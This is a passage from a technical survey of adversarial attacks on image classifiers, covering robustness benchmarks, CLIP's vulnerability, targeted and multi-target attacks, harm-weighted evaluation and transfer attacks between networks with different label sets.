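Bunzel's 75.3% for CIFAR-10 and 44.8% for CIFAR-100 match the AutoAttack scores of MeanSparse, a method that adds a step to a finished network to suppress small variations in its features. When attackers adapted their method to this step, using an approximation of it to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 42.3%, below the 73.7% and 42.7% that the original networks score without the step. MeanSparse therefore made the networks harder for AutoAttack to fool without making them more robust. The ImageNet figure may be too high for the same reason.

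Croce and colleagues try to limit such cases by accepting only defences in which the model gives the same output every time for the same input, runs no optimisation procedure while classifying, and generally has usable gradients. Defences that break these rules often block gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust.

Even with reliable tests, the four results do not rank the datasets by safety, because the attacks were allowed changes of different sizes. The $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR, but a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so the largest allowed change is 3.5 times as large in $\ell_2$ norm.

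CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are easier to compare, particularly for the two networks trained with 50 million generated images, because these share a design and a training method. Attacks succeeded on 24% of correctly classified images for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. The gap again reflects both the difference in labels and CIFAR-100's smaller number of examples per label.

### Very broad training without a defence

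The broadest training sets contain hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. It is a zero-shot classifier, which means it can classify an image without further training on the possible labels. It does this by comparing the image with a written description of each label, such as "a photo of a dog".

Training on data as broad as CLIP's gives almost no protection against optimised attacks. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on eight datasets, including pets, food, cars and flowers. Attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 cut its average accuracy from 70.3% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 10.8% on STL, a set of ordinary objects, and from 52.7% to zero on cars.

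A budget of 0.5 is tiny for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, it shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step, compared with more than two steps on a CIFAR image. An attacker who must use whole steps could change only about 11% of the values by one step each.

Choi and colleagues also tested CLIP on ImageNet, alongside a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. The attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 58.2% to 1.4% and the ResNet-50's from 74.4% to 5.2%. It succeeded on about 98% of the images that CLIP had classified correctly, compared with 93% for the ResNet-50. The two models differ in design and training method as well as in data, so this does not show that broad data made CLIP more fragile. But training on more than 300 times as many images clearly did not make up for the lack of a defence.

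Broad data can still contribute to a defence if something in the system uses it to remove the attacker's change. Choi and colleagues did this with a text-to-image model, which had learned from broad data what pictures look like. Their system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, cleans them with the text-to-image model, and takes a majority vote of CLIP's answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct label wins a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, no attack shorter than

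$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote of about 98% guarantees resistance up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5.

After Choi and colleagues adapted both models to the labels using a few generated images, average accuracy under attack on the eight datasets rose from 4.0% to 53.7%. Clean accuracy was 69.6%, almost as high as before. They could guarantee correct answers for 44.5% of the images, whatever the attack. The same approach raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 5.2% to 57.0%, compared with 51.0% for adversarial training. The gains were smaller on more specialised images, with CLIP's accuracy under attack rising from zero to 29.0% on satellite images and to 11.5% on photographs of crop diseases. However, each classification requires running both models many times.

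### Changes that nobody optimised against the model

Broad training looks much better when the altered images do not depend on the model under test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 ImageNet classifiers whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It uses six kinds of altered image:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
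- partly transparent circles and other shapes laid over the picture, in two versions with different patterns;
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds;
- 19 common kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths;
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other artistic versions of the objects.

The paper calls all of these black-box attacks, but none of them searches for a change that fools a particular model. They are closer to a test of natural shifts, with some artificial patterns added.

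The best model overall, DINOv2-G, had an average error rate of 10.3% on images it had classified correctly before the change, compared with about 50% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In analyses of one factor at a time, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of training images and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size.

Larger models usually train on more images, so these figures partly count the same improvement twice. A joint fit gives

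$$\text{error rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

From 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the separate fit predicts an improvement of 13.5 points, while the joint fit predicts only 2.0. The joint fit still mixes models with different designs and training methods, so it doesn't establish how much the data contribute.

Comparisons within one model family suggest that the joint fit understates the effect of data. A BEiTv2 model trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images had an error rate of 25.4%. A model of the same size that was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, for about 14 million images in all, had an error rate of 20.1%. The joint fit predicts that this much extra data would lower the error rate by only half a percentage point. The larger version also has many more labels, so the two models differ in all three kinds of breadth.

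Comparing four versions of CLIP gives more detail about the effect of training data. The figures are error rates on images that each model classified correctly before the images were altered. The rates for artistic images are estimates because those images have no unaltered originals.

| Training data | Overall | Changed hue | Heaviest circle mask | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 27.1% | 16.1% | 83.0% | 9.5% |
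| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 24.3% | 14.5% | 77.3% | 8.3% |
| DFN, 2 billion images filtered for quality | 24.0% | 10.8% | 87.7% | 9.0% |
| EVA-02, 2 billion images from two collections | 18.5% | 11.5% | 69.8% | 6.3% |

The two middle rows give the clearest comparison, because the paper's list of models shows that the smaller MetaCLIP model has a different activation function and that EVA-02 is a separate variant of CLIP. The paper nevertheless describes all four models as identical apart from their training data, and attributes EVA-02's lead to its mixture of sources. The two middle models have almost equal overall rates, but the one trained on filtered data does better with changed colours and worse with heavy masks. The filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, leaving the model with fewer examples to learn from.

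How people select training images can matter more than how many they use. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million curated images, had a slightly lower error rate than a SigLIP 2 model of almost the same size trained on about 155 times as many. Across all the models, those trained on images collected from the web had error rates about 7 points higher than others trained on the same amount of data.

Training on a small amount of the right data can also work as well as training on a very large general collection. An ordinary ResNet-50 was trained for three more passes through ImageNet, with geometric masks on half of the pictures. It then scored 87.2% on ten ImageNet classes under a different and much heavier mask, compared with 26.2% without the extra training. DINOv2-B scored about the same, at 86.5%. Six people stayed above 93% on a version of the same test, so the masked pictures were still recognisable.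 The extra training also helped with new shapes, rotations and strengths of mask, but not with new colour schemes.

### Why breadth helps less against an attacker

Natural changes often appear in broad training data. A web collection contains sketches, paintings and toys, so a model trained on it has already seen many of the artistic versions in the test. In the study of 36 models, as the amount of training data increased, error rates fell much more steeply on artistic images than on corruptions such as noise and blur, which are rare in ordinary training sets. The two BEiTv2 models failed on 35% and 31% of the artistic images, while the four CLIP models failed on less than 10%. On images with changed hues, where web data offer less of an advantage, the BEiTv2 models did better than all four CLIP models.

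A training set cannot cover optimised attacks, because they have no fixed appearance. The attacker computes them from the model's own weaknesses, and further training replaces those weaknesses with different ones. A broader dataset may stop the model from relying on some of the fragile patterns that ordinary training rewards, because a quirk of one camera will not hold across many cameras. Attackers can still exploit any fragile patterns that hold across all the sources.

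Random noise also hardly moves an image towards the boundary, as in Sutton and colleagues' example, and this adds to the difference. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary, and random noise of length $r$ is added to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The noise typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only $r/388$. If the image starts at twice that distance from the boundary, the noise causes an error 2.3% of the time. If broader training doubles the image's distance from the boundary, the noise causes an error only about once in 30,000 tries. But an attacker can move the image straight towards the boundary, so the change they need only grows from 0.5% to 1% of the noise's length.

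The same reasoning applies to any change that does not depend on the boundary's position, even though natural shifts are not random noise and real boundaries are not flat. A modest improvement can remove most accidental errors and still leave an adversarial example close to almost every image.

Robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to natural changes either. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The network with ordinary training classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the common corruptions in the same benchmark, so fog is an exception. A developer who expects both bad weather and deliberate attacks still has to test for each separately.

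## Attacks that use a known label set

An attacker who knows a classifier's label set can target any label in it. In the worked example, the cat photograph needed a change of size 0.5 to be classified as *dog* and twice that to be classified as *truck*. The label set also helps an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, because searching for each wrong label separately can find errors that a single search misses.

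### A search for every wrong label

Untargeted PGD raises a single loss. One common choice is the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the score of the true label:

$$\max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)$$

The attack succeeds once this number is above zero. But the search may head towards one wrong label and get stuck, even when it could have reached another. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, avoid this with an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs PGD once for each wrong label $t$ and raises only $f_t - f_y$ in each run.

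They illustrate the difference with a linear classifier that has three labels and takes a single number as input. Increasing the number raises the score of one wrong label, but not enough to change the prediction within the perturbation budget. Decreasing it within the same budget can make the classifier predict the other wrong label. The margin loss rises in both directions, so PGD moves toward whichever side of the original input its random starting point is on. With two random starts, PGD finds the error 75% of the time. MultiTargeted always finds it in two runs.

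The same holds for any linear classifier under the usual budgets, provided MultiTargeted has at least one run per wrong label. Each difference $f_t - f_y$ is linear and has no local peaks, but the largest of several differences can have many. In a million simulated attacks on random three-label classifiers, PGD with two starts found 96.2% of the errors that existed. When the attack could reach only one of the two wrong labels, PGD found 92.4%. Attacks on a robust classifier can reach few wrong labels, so ordinary PGD is most likely to overestimate the robustness of the models that are hardest to attack.

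Neural networks have no such guarantee, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. In practice, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of a public CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group to 44.0% and of a TRADES network to 53.1%, the lowest on each leaderboard at the time. A full search takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, but the attacker can save time by trying only the wrong labels with the highest scores.

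### Easy and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways to choose the target of an attack:

- **Best case:** attack every wrong label and keep the one that needs the smallest change.
- **Average case:** pick a wrong label at random.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong label and keep the one that needs the largest change.

An untargeted attack is at least as easy as the best case, because any wrong label counts as success. Their attack succeeded on every image against networks without a defence, and the table shows the average $\ell_2$ change it needed.

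| Dataset | Labels | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

The choice of target matters most on ImageNet, whose longer list of labels is likely to contain both a closer nearest label and a more distant furthest one. The true spread is probably wider, since Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random targets for each ImageNet photograph. The CIFAR-10 ratio is somewhat inflated, because the network was already wrong on 20% of the images, and these count as needing no change in the best case. Without them the ratio would be about 2.4. Even the worst-case change on ImageNet, if spread evenly over a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, would shift each value by only about one brightness step.

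Trying every label to find the hardest one is slow. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead targeted the least-likely label, the one to which the network gives the lowest probability for that image. They chose it because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely label is usually very different from the true one, so the network might mistake a dog for an airplane.

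The least-likely label is not always the hardest to reach, because the distance to a label depends on how quickly the scores change as the image changes, as well as on the scores themselves.

### Targets chosen by meaning

The least-likely label also depends on incidental details of the image, such as the background, and differs from one network to another. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, therefore chose targets using only the label names. They used two language models, BERT and TinyLLAMA, and the image–text model CLIP to turn each name into a vector, then compared the vectors to find the most and least similar label for each ImageNet class. An attacker could find the same labels without access to the classifier or any images.

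They tested the targets on three ImageNet networks with five attacks. The table shows how often each attack reached its target on one of the networks, EfficientNetV2-B0, when CLIP chose the targets.

| Attack | Most similar label | Least similar label |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 27% | 1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 28% | 1% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs | 20% | 0% |
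| Iterative attack with momentum | 99% | 97% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% |

Similarity made a large difference to the success of the weaker attacks and almost none to that of the strong ones. Some targets may still have been closer than others for PGD, because the success rate of an attack that reaches every target doesn't measure how far it had to move the image. Minimum distortion would be a better measure. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached every target in their own tests, so its low success here is probably due to the settings.

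The one-step attack changed the label of 88% of the images whichever kind of target it used, but it changed the label to the least similar one for only 1%. An attacker can therefore cause errors reliably but has almost no control over which wrong label the classifier assigns.

For comparison, Filus and Cruz-Duarte chose targets with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Averaged over all networks and attacks, the most similar labels from WordNet and CLIP were about equally easy to reach (56% and 55%), and those from the language models were harder (48% for BERT and 46% for TinyLLAMA). CLIP's least similar labels were the hardest to reach (39%, compared with 44% for WordNet's). WordNet gives many distant labels the same similarity score, so it is less useful for picking the most distant one.

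How hard a target class is to attack depends on more than its meaning. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted attacks on seven CIFAR-100 networks, computed with CLIP as the surrogate. On average, the attacks succeeded 93.6% of the time when the target was *bicycle* and 40.5% when it was *road*. The paper attributes this to networks recognising some classes by robust features, such as colours, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. But the success rate for *road* was between 15% and 27% on the five convolutional networks, and 93% and 87% on the two transformers. The difficulty must therefore depend on what each network has learned about roads as well as on the class itself.

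### The price of control

In their experiments on image resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much more a targeted attack has to change an image than an untargeted one. They used each label in turn as the target and attacked every test image that neither belonged to that class nor already had that label. They then compared the mean squared change needed for 90% of these attacks to succeed with the figure for untargeted attacks.

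The table gives the ratio of the targeted figure to the untargeted one. It also gives the square root of that ratio, which is the ratio of the typical change per pixel value, because squared changes exaggerate the difference a viewer would see.

| Dataset and target | Squared change, 64×64 | Change per value, 64×64 | Squared change, 400×400 | Change per value, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 1.95 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
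| VegSeed, hardest | 6.25 | 2.50 | 3.15 | 1.77 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 1.89 | 2.63 | 1.62 |
| Food-30, hardest | 5.46 | 2.34 | 4.41 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 1.86 | 3.90 | 1.97 |
| ResynthDB, hardest | 6.46 | 2.54 | 6.48 | 2.55 |

An attacker who wants a specific wrong label has to change each value in the image 1.5 to 2 times as much on average as one who accepts any wrong label, and up to about 2.5 times as much for the hardest target. The change is still small. On VegSeed at 400 by 400 pixels, an untargeted attack needed 1.7 brightness steps per value, while a targeted attack needed 2.5 for the average target and 3.0 for the hardest. In practice, an attacker could reach every target from every true class.

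Control required relatively smaller changes at higher resolution on VegSeed and Food-30. The evidence is clearest for Food-30, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the most robust network at each resolution, and for Food-30 this was always an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its ratio of squared changes fell with each increase in resolution, from 3.56 to 3.17, 2.92 and 2.63.

On ResynthDB the ratio fell to 2.27 at 128 by 128 pixels and rose to 3.90 at 400 by 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest numerical error as the cause, since the perturbations at that size are extremely small. Another possible cause is that the most robust network had a different design at 64, 256 and 400 pixels. All the ratios may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but used a fixed one for the targeted attacks.

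### A geometric argument for cheap control

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the inevitability theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to targeted attacks. The original proof relies on the wrong labels together filling at least half of the cube of possible images, so at most a fraction $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube is more than $\varepsilon$ away from all of them. A single target label may fill much less than half, so the proof for targeted attacks needs an extra step.

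Suppose the target's decision region fills a share $V$ of the cube. Enlarging the region by slightly more than

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}$$

brings it to at least half. If it didn't, the points outside the enlarged region would fill more than half of the cube. By the same inequality, less than a share $V$ of the cube could then lie further than this distance from them. But the whole target region lies at least that far away and fills a share $V$, which is a contradiction. Once the enlarged region fills half of the cube, the original argument applies, so a total distance of about $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ is enough to reach the target from almost everywhere.

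If ten labels share the cube equally, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.86. With a thousand labels it is only 1.48, which in a 224 by 224 colour image is less than one brightness step per pixel value. This extra distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but for a fixed change per value, $\varepsilon$ grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. The extra distance needed to choose the target therefore shrinks towards zero as a fraction of $\varepsilon$.

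The theorem assumes that the number of labels stays fixed as the images grow and that every decision region keeps at least some fixed share of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the regions together fill the cube and an accurate classifier must give each class a noticeable part of it. Their own measurements cast doubt on the claim about accurate classifiers. If the images of a class occupy a tiny and shrinking part of the cube, a classifier can label all of them correctly and still give that class a tiny region. Like the original theorem, this one guarantees nothing useful when classes are so localised.

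The measured distances do not closely match the argument either. On VegSeed, the average target added an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.7 at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.3 at 400 by 400, which is close to a fixed amount. On Food-30, the extra distance rose from 1.7 to 3.2. It shrank relative to the distance for untargeted attacks only because the untargeted distance grew faster.

### One perturbation for many images and targets

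An attacker can even choose a different target for each of many images and reach all of them with the same perturbation. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, searched for a single change $P$ that gives every image $X_i$ its own target label $t_i$:

$$\hat{k}(X_i + P) = t_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

The attack used gradient descent to lower the average targeted loss over all the images. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The targets were chosen at random from the 1,000 ImageNet labels. With up to about 160 images, the attack reached every target within 200 steps. It worked just as well on images of random noise. The perturbations were considerably larger than the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, though they became smaller at higher resolution.

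Fort used this result to estimate how many separate class regions surround an image. If a random perturbation gives each image a random label out of $C$, it gives all $n$ images their targets with probability $C^{-n}$. For at least one suitable perturbation to exist, he reasoned, each image needs about

$$N \approx C^n$$

regions within reach. For 100 images and 1,000 labels that is $10^{300}$, far too many for a developer to cover by adding examples from each region to the training set.

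This estimate is probably much too high, because multi-attacks are possible with very few regions. Suppose there are only two labels, and each image lies at a distance $r$ from a single flat boundary. If the boundaries of different images are at right angles to one another, the attacker can add together one step for each image that has to change its label, without affecting the labels of the others. A single perturbation can then produce any combination of labels, for as many images as there are pixel values. For $n$ images, the formula would give $2^n$ regions around each image, when there are only two. Fort's experiment does show that the boundaries near different images face in different enough directions for an attacker to combine many attacks. In the two-label example, crossing all $n$ boundaries takes a perturbation of length $r\sqrt{n}$, which may be why his perturbations were so large.

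The training labels also affect how well multi-attacks work. Fort trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and another with the labels shuffled at random, then attacked 128 images at once. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack at any given perturbation size, and a single perturbation could reach more targets. This fits Sanyal and colleagues' finding that networks become vulnerable when they fit wrong labels, since shuffling makes about nine in ten CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Averaging the scores of several independently trained networks reduced the number of images that one perturbation could control.

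### Misclassification into similar classes

When the attacker doesn't control the target, the wrong label is usually close in meaning to the right one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. They used PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack to make these examples from 19,025 ImageNet photographs that all seven networks in the study classified correctly.

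In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the five labels the fooled network had rated most likely for the original photograph, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The top label was the correct one, so most errors went to one of the next four, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

The researchers also used the ImageNet class hierarchy to check whether the wrong label was in the same group as the right one. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong labels that would be in the same group if they were chosen at random.

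| Group | Labels in group | Wrong label in same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Among the narrower groups, canines have the highest share partly because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. Relative to chance, the effect is much stronger in the small groups. A canine is six to seven times as likely to stay a canine as it would be if the wrong label were chosen at random, and a crustacean is almost 60 times as likely to stay a crustacean.

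The way the researchers collected the examples favours such near misses. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), a companion study, describes the procedure. The attack targeted a random label on one network and tried up to five different targets if it failed. After every step, the researchers checked whether the other six networks' predictions had changed, and they saved the examples with the smallest perturbations. They therefore tended to record each network's first wrong label, which is likely to be similar to the correct one. A longer attack might have pushed the image further from its original class.

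Many of the photographs were also close to a decision boundary before any attack. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255. Within that limit, ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one network mislabel 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs. A successful attack on one of these photographs is therefore weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

Ozbulak and colleagues question whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. That depends on the application. The confusion matters in an app that identifies breeds, but where only broader distinctions matter, the success rate of an untargeted attack on a fine-grained label set overstates the harm.

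Ma and colleagues found in tests on CIFAR-100 that ignoring harmless errors when scoring a model, without also changing the attack, makes the model look safer than it is.

### Tests that reflect harm

**Targeted tests** exclude most trivial errors, because a random ImageNet label is seldom similar to the true one. But a test with a single target can make a model look safer than it is. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change 2.3 times as large for the hardest target as for a random one, so a network may resist the hardest target and still be vulnerable to many others that are just as harmful. An attacker who accepts any of them will choose the easiest. The test should therefore try every harmful label as a target and count a success if any attempt works, as MultiTargeted does for all wrong labels.

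**Scores based on class similarity** measure how far a wrong answer is from the true label. Filus and Cruz-Duarte use a dissimilarity score, which ranks all labels by their similarity to the true one and scales the rank of the network's answer from 0 to 1. Attacks aimed at the most similar labels according to WordNet scored 0.12 on average, and those aimed at the least similar scored 0.29. Even a failed targeted attack contributes to the score if it pushes the answer towards a distant label. Because the ranking comes from the weights of the network under attack, the same error can score differently on different networks.

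A fixed hierarchy such as WordNet solves that problem, but it measures how close labels are in meaning, not how harmful it would be to confuse them. For example, an edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be close together in the hierarchy.

Class similarity can also change the attacker's budget instead of the score. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure a perturbation by how far it moves the image towards a different true label:

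$$d(x, \delta) = \max_u \frac{\max(\delta \cdot u,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here $u$ is a direction in which the true label eventually changes, and $g(x,u)$ is the distance at which it changes. In practice, these directions are estimated from training images with other labels. Heavy blur or noise can then fit within the budget even though an equally large change towards another class does not. The measure can also account for the WordNet distance between labels. It helps to decide which perturbations an attacker may use, but a separate score is still needed to measure how harmful the resulting error is.

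The most direct way to represent harm is to assign a cost to each confusion. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a matrix in which the entry $C_{jk}$ is the cost of an attack that turns class $j$ into class $k$. A harmless confusion has a cost of zero. The paper measures robust cost, which is the total cost of the possible attacks divided by the number of images for which at least one error has a nonzero cost.

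Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this approach to larger networks. Their classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, as Choi and colleagues' defence does. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leads to the correct label with probability $p_y$ and to label $k$ with probability $p_k$, then no attack shorter than

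$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k \in \Omega} p_k\big)\Big]$$

can cause a costly error, where $\Omega$ is the set of labels with a cost above zero for that image. The ordinary guarantee uses the same formula with every wrong label in $\Omega$, so it is never larger.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a cat photograph as cat 80% of the time, dog 18% and truck 2%. The guarantee against any error extends to a distance of 0.44. If mistaking a cat for a dog is acceptable, the guarantee against an unacceptable error extends to 0.72 for the same classifier and photograph.

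With only two labels, this recalculation gains nothing. Xin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a malignant tumour benign, which is much worse for the patient than the reverse. The only wrong label for an image of a malignant tumour is the more harmful one, so the guaranteed distance does not change. The developer can still use the relative harm of each error to decide which images to protect during training. Xin and colleagues' training method increased robustness against the more harmful errors while largely preserving overall accuracy.

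A thousand labels allow 999,000 confusions, so in practice a developer would have to fill most of the cost matrix by a rule, such as zero for confusions within a coarse class and one for confusions between coarse classes. With that rule, the test counts exactly the errors that Ma and colleagues' attack on the coarse class is designed to cause.

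## Attacks across different or unknown label sets

Attacks can transfer from a surrogate model because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. But the surrogate may have different labels from the classifier under attack, called the victim. A targeted attack then needs a way to aim for a label the surrogate doesn't have.

An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. The best-informed attacker has the victim classifier's training images and labels. Others have the same labels but different images, or have different labels but can see how the classifier labels some images. The least-informed attacker has different labels and never sees the classifier's output.

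### Same data and same labels

Most published transfer rates are for the best-informed attacker. Transfer is uncertain even in this setting. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them on the same 1,000 photographs with ImageNet labels. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, a basic iterative attack fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of the images, but fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. A stronger attack, GRA, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% and the vision transformer on 46.3%.

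Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, point out that researchers usually test transfer between ready-made networks trained on the same public dataset, which has probably led them to overestimate how well attacks work in practice. Convenience is one reason for this choice. Another is that other cases take a lot of computation to study. For *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had to train a new surrogate and a new victim for every combination of shared images and shared labels. One experiment on CIFAR-100 took about 312 hours of GPU time, and they estimated that a full version on ImageNet would take 40,000 hours.

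Richards and colleagues consider the usual assumption unrealistic, because companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. Many also don't disclose every class their models recognise. Antivirus products, for example, each have their own list of malware families. A hospital might grade patients' pain from photographs of their faces, and a patient seeking drugs could collect similar photographs without knowing which pain scale the hospital uses.

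### Partly shared images and labels

To measure the effect of overlap, Richards and colleagues trained the surrogate and the victim on half of a dataset's classes each. They varied how many classes the two shared, and how many training images they shared within those classes, while keeping the size of the training sets fixed. In one combination, the attacker had the right labels but none of the victim's images. The researchers used untargeted PGD and measured how far it lowered the victim's accuracy on the shared classes. The table shows how strongly this drop correlated with each kind of overlap. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of small ImageNet photographs.

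| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, shared images helped the attacker much more than shared labels did. On CIFAR-100, attacks even worked slightly better when the networks had fewer classes in common, a result Richards and colleagues could not explain.

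Fewer shared classes also made success vary more from run to run on both of these datasets. This matters to an attacker who has only one chance and cannot test the attack first. Richards and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty with a version of PGD that ignores a changing random selection of the surrogate's labels. This keeps the attack from relying on a wrong label, such as another breed of dog, that the victim model may not have. Its success hardly depended on the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the number of shared images.

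Adversarially training both networks made the victim do worse under attack, by up to 5.9 percentage points, and the drop was largest when the networks shared few classes. The adversarially trained surrogate may have produced attacks that transfer better, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that adversarial training weakened the victim.

### Proxy classes for missing targets

Inkawhich and colleagues studied targeted attacks between networks with no labels in common. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to answer *snake*, but the surrogate has no such label. The attacker first sends ordinary, unaltered pictures of the surrogate's classes to the victim and records the answers in a class correspondence matrix:

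$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } i \text{ that the victim labels } j}{\text{number of images of class } i}$$

The victim must assign every picture one of its own labels, even if none fits. If it labels 70 out of 100 lizard pictures *snake*, the entry for lizard and snake is 0.7, and lizard can serve as a proxy class for snake. The attacker then alters a photograph so that the surrogate classifies it as a lizard, hoping that the victim will classify it as a snake.

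Inkawhich and colleagues combined ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as *bird* or *big cat*, and divided these between attacker and victim in two ways. In the first test, many of the victim's classes had a close counterpart among the attacker's. For example, the attacker had hounds and spaniels, while the victim had terriers and retrievers. In the second test, the attacker had all the dogs, and the victim had all the cats and road vehicles. The attacker used two surrogates together against six victims of different designs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The tests used only photographs that the victim had classified correctly.

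They compared two kinds of attack. One works on the surrogate's output scores and makes the surrogate give the proxy label with high confidence. The other works on internal features, the numbers that the surrogate's middle layers compute, and makes them resemble those of the proxy class and differ from those of the original photograph. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six victims. The last column counts every wrong answer that the feature attack caused, whether or not it was the target.

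| Test | Target | Proxy | Target reached, output scores | Target reached, internal features | Any error, internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dog | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| First | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| First | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| First | Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| First | Crab | Turtle | 6.6% | 25.1% | 62.3% |
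| First | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |
| Second | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| Second | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| Second | House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 22.5% | 59.7% |
| Second | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

The attack on internal features was far more successful. The surrogate's output layer separates labels that the victim doesn't have. The surrogate's middle layers respond to textures and parts, such as scales or jointed legs, that are useful for both label sets. The figure for dogs is somewhat inflated because either of the victim's two dog labels counted as a success.

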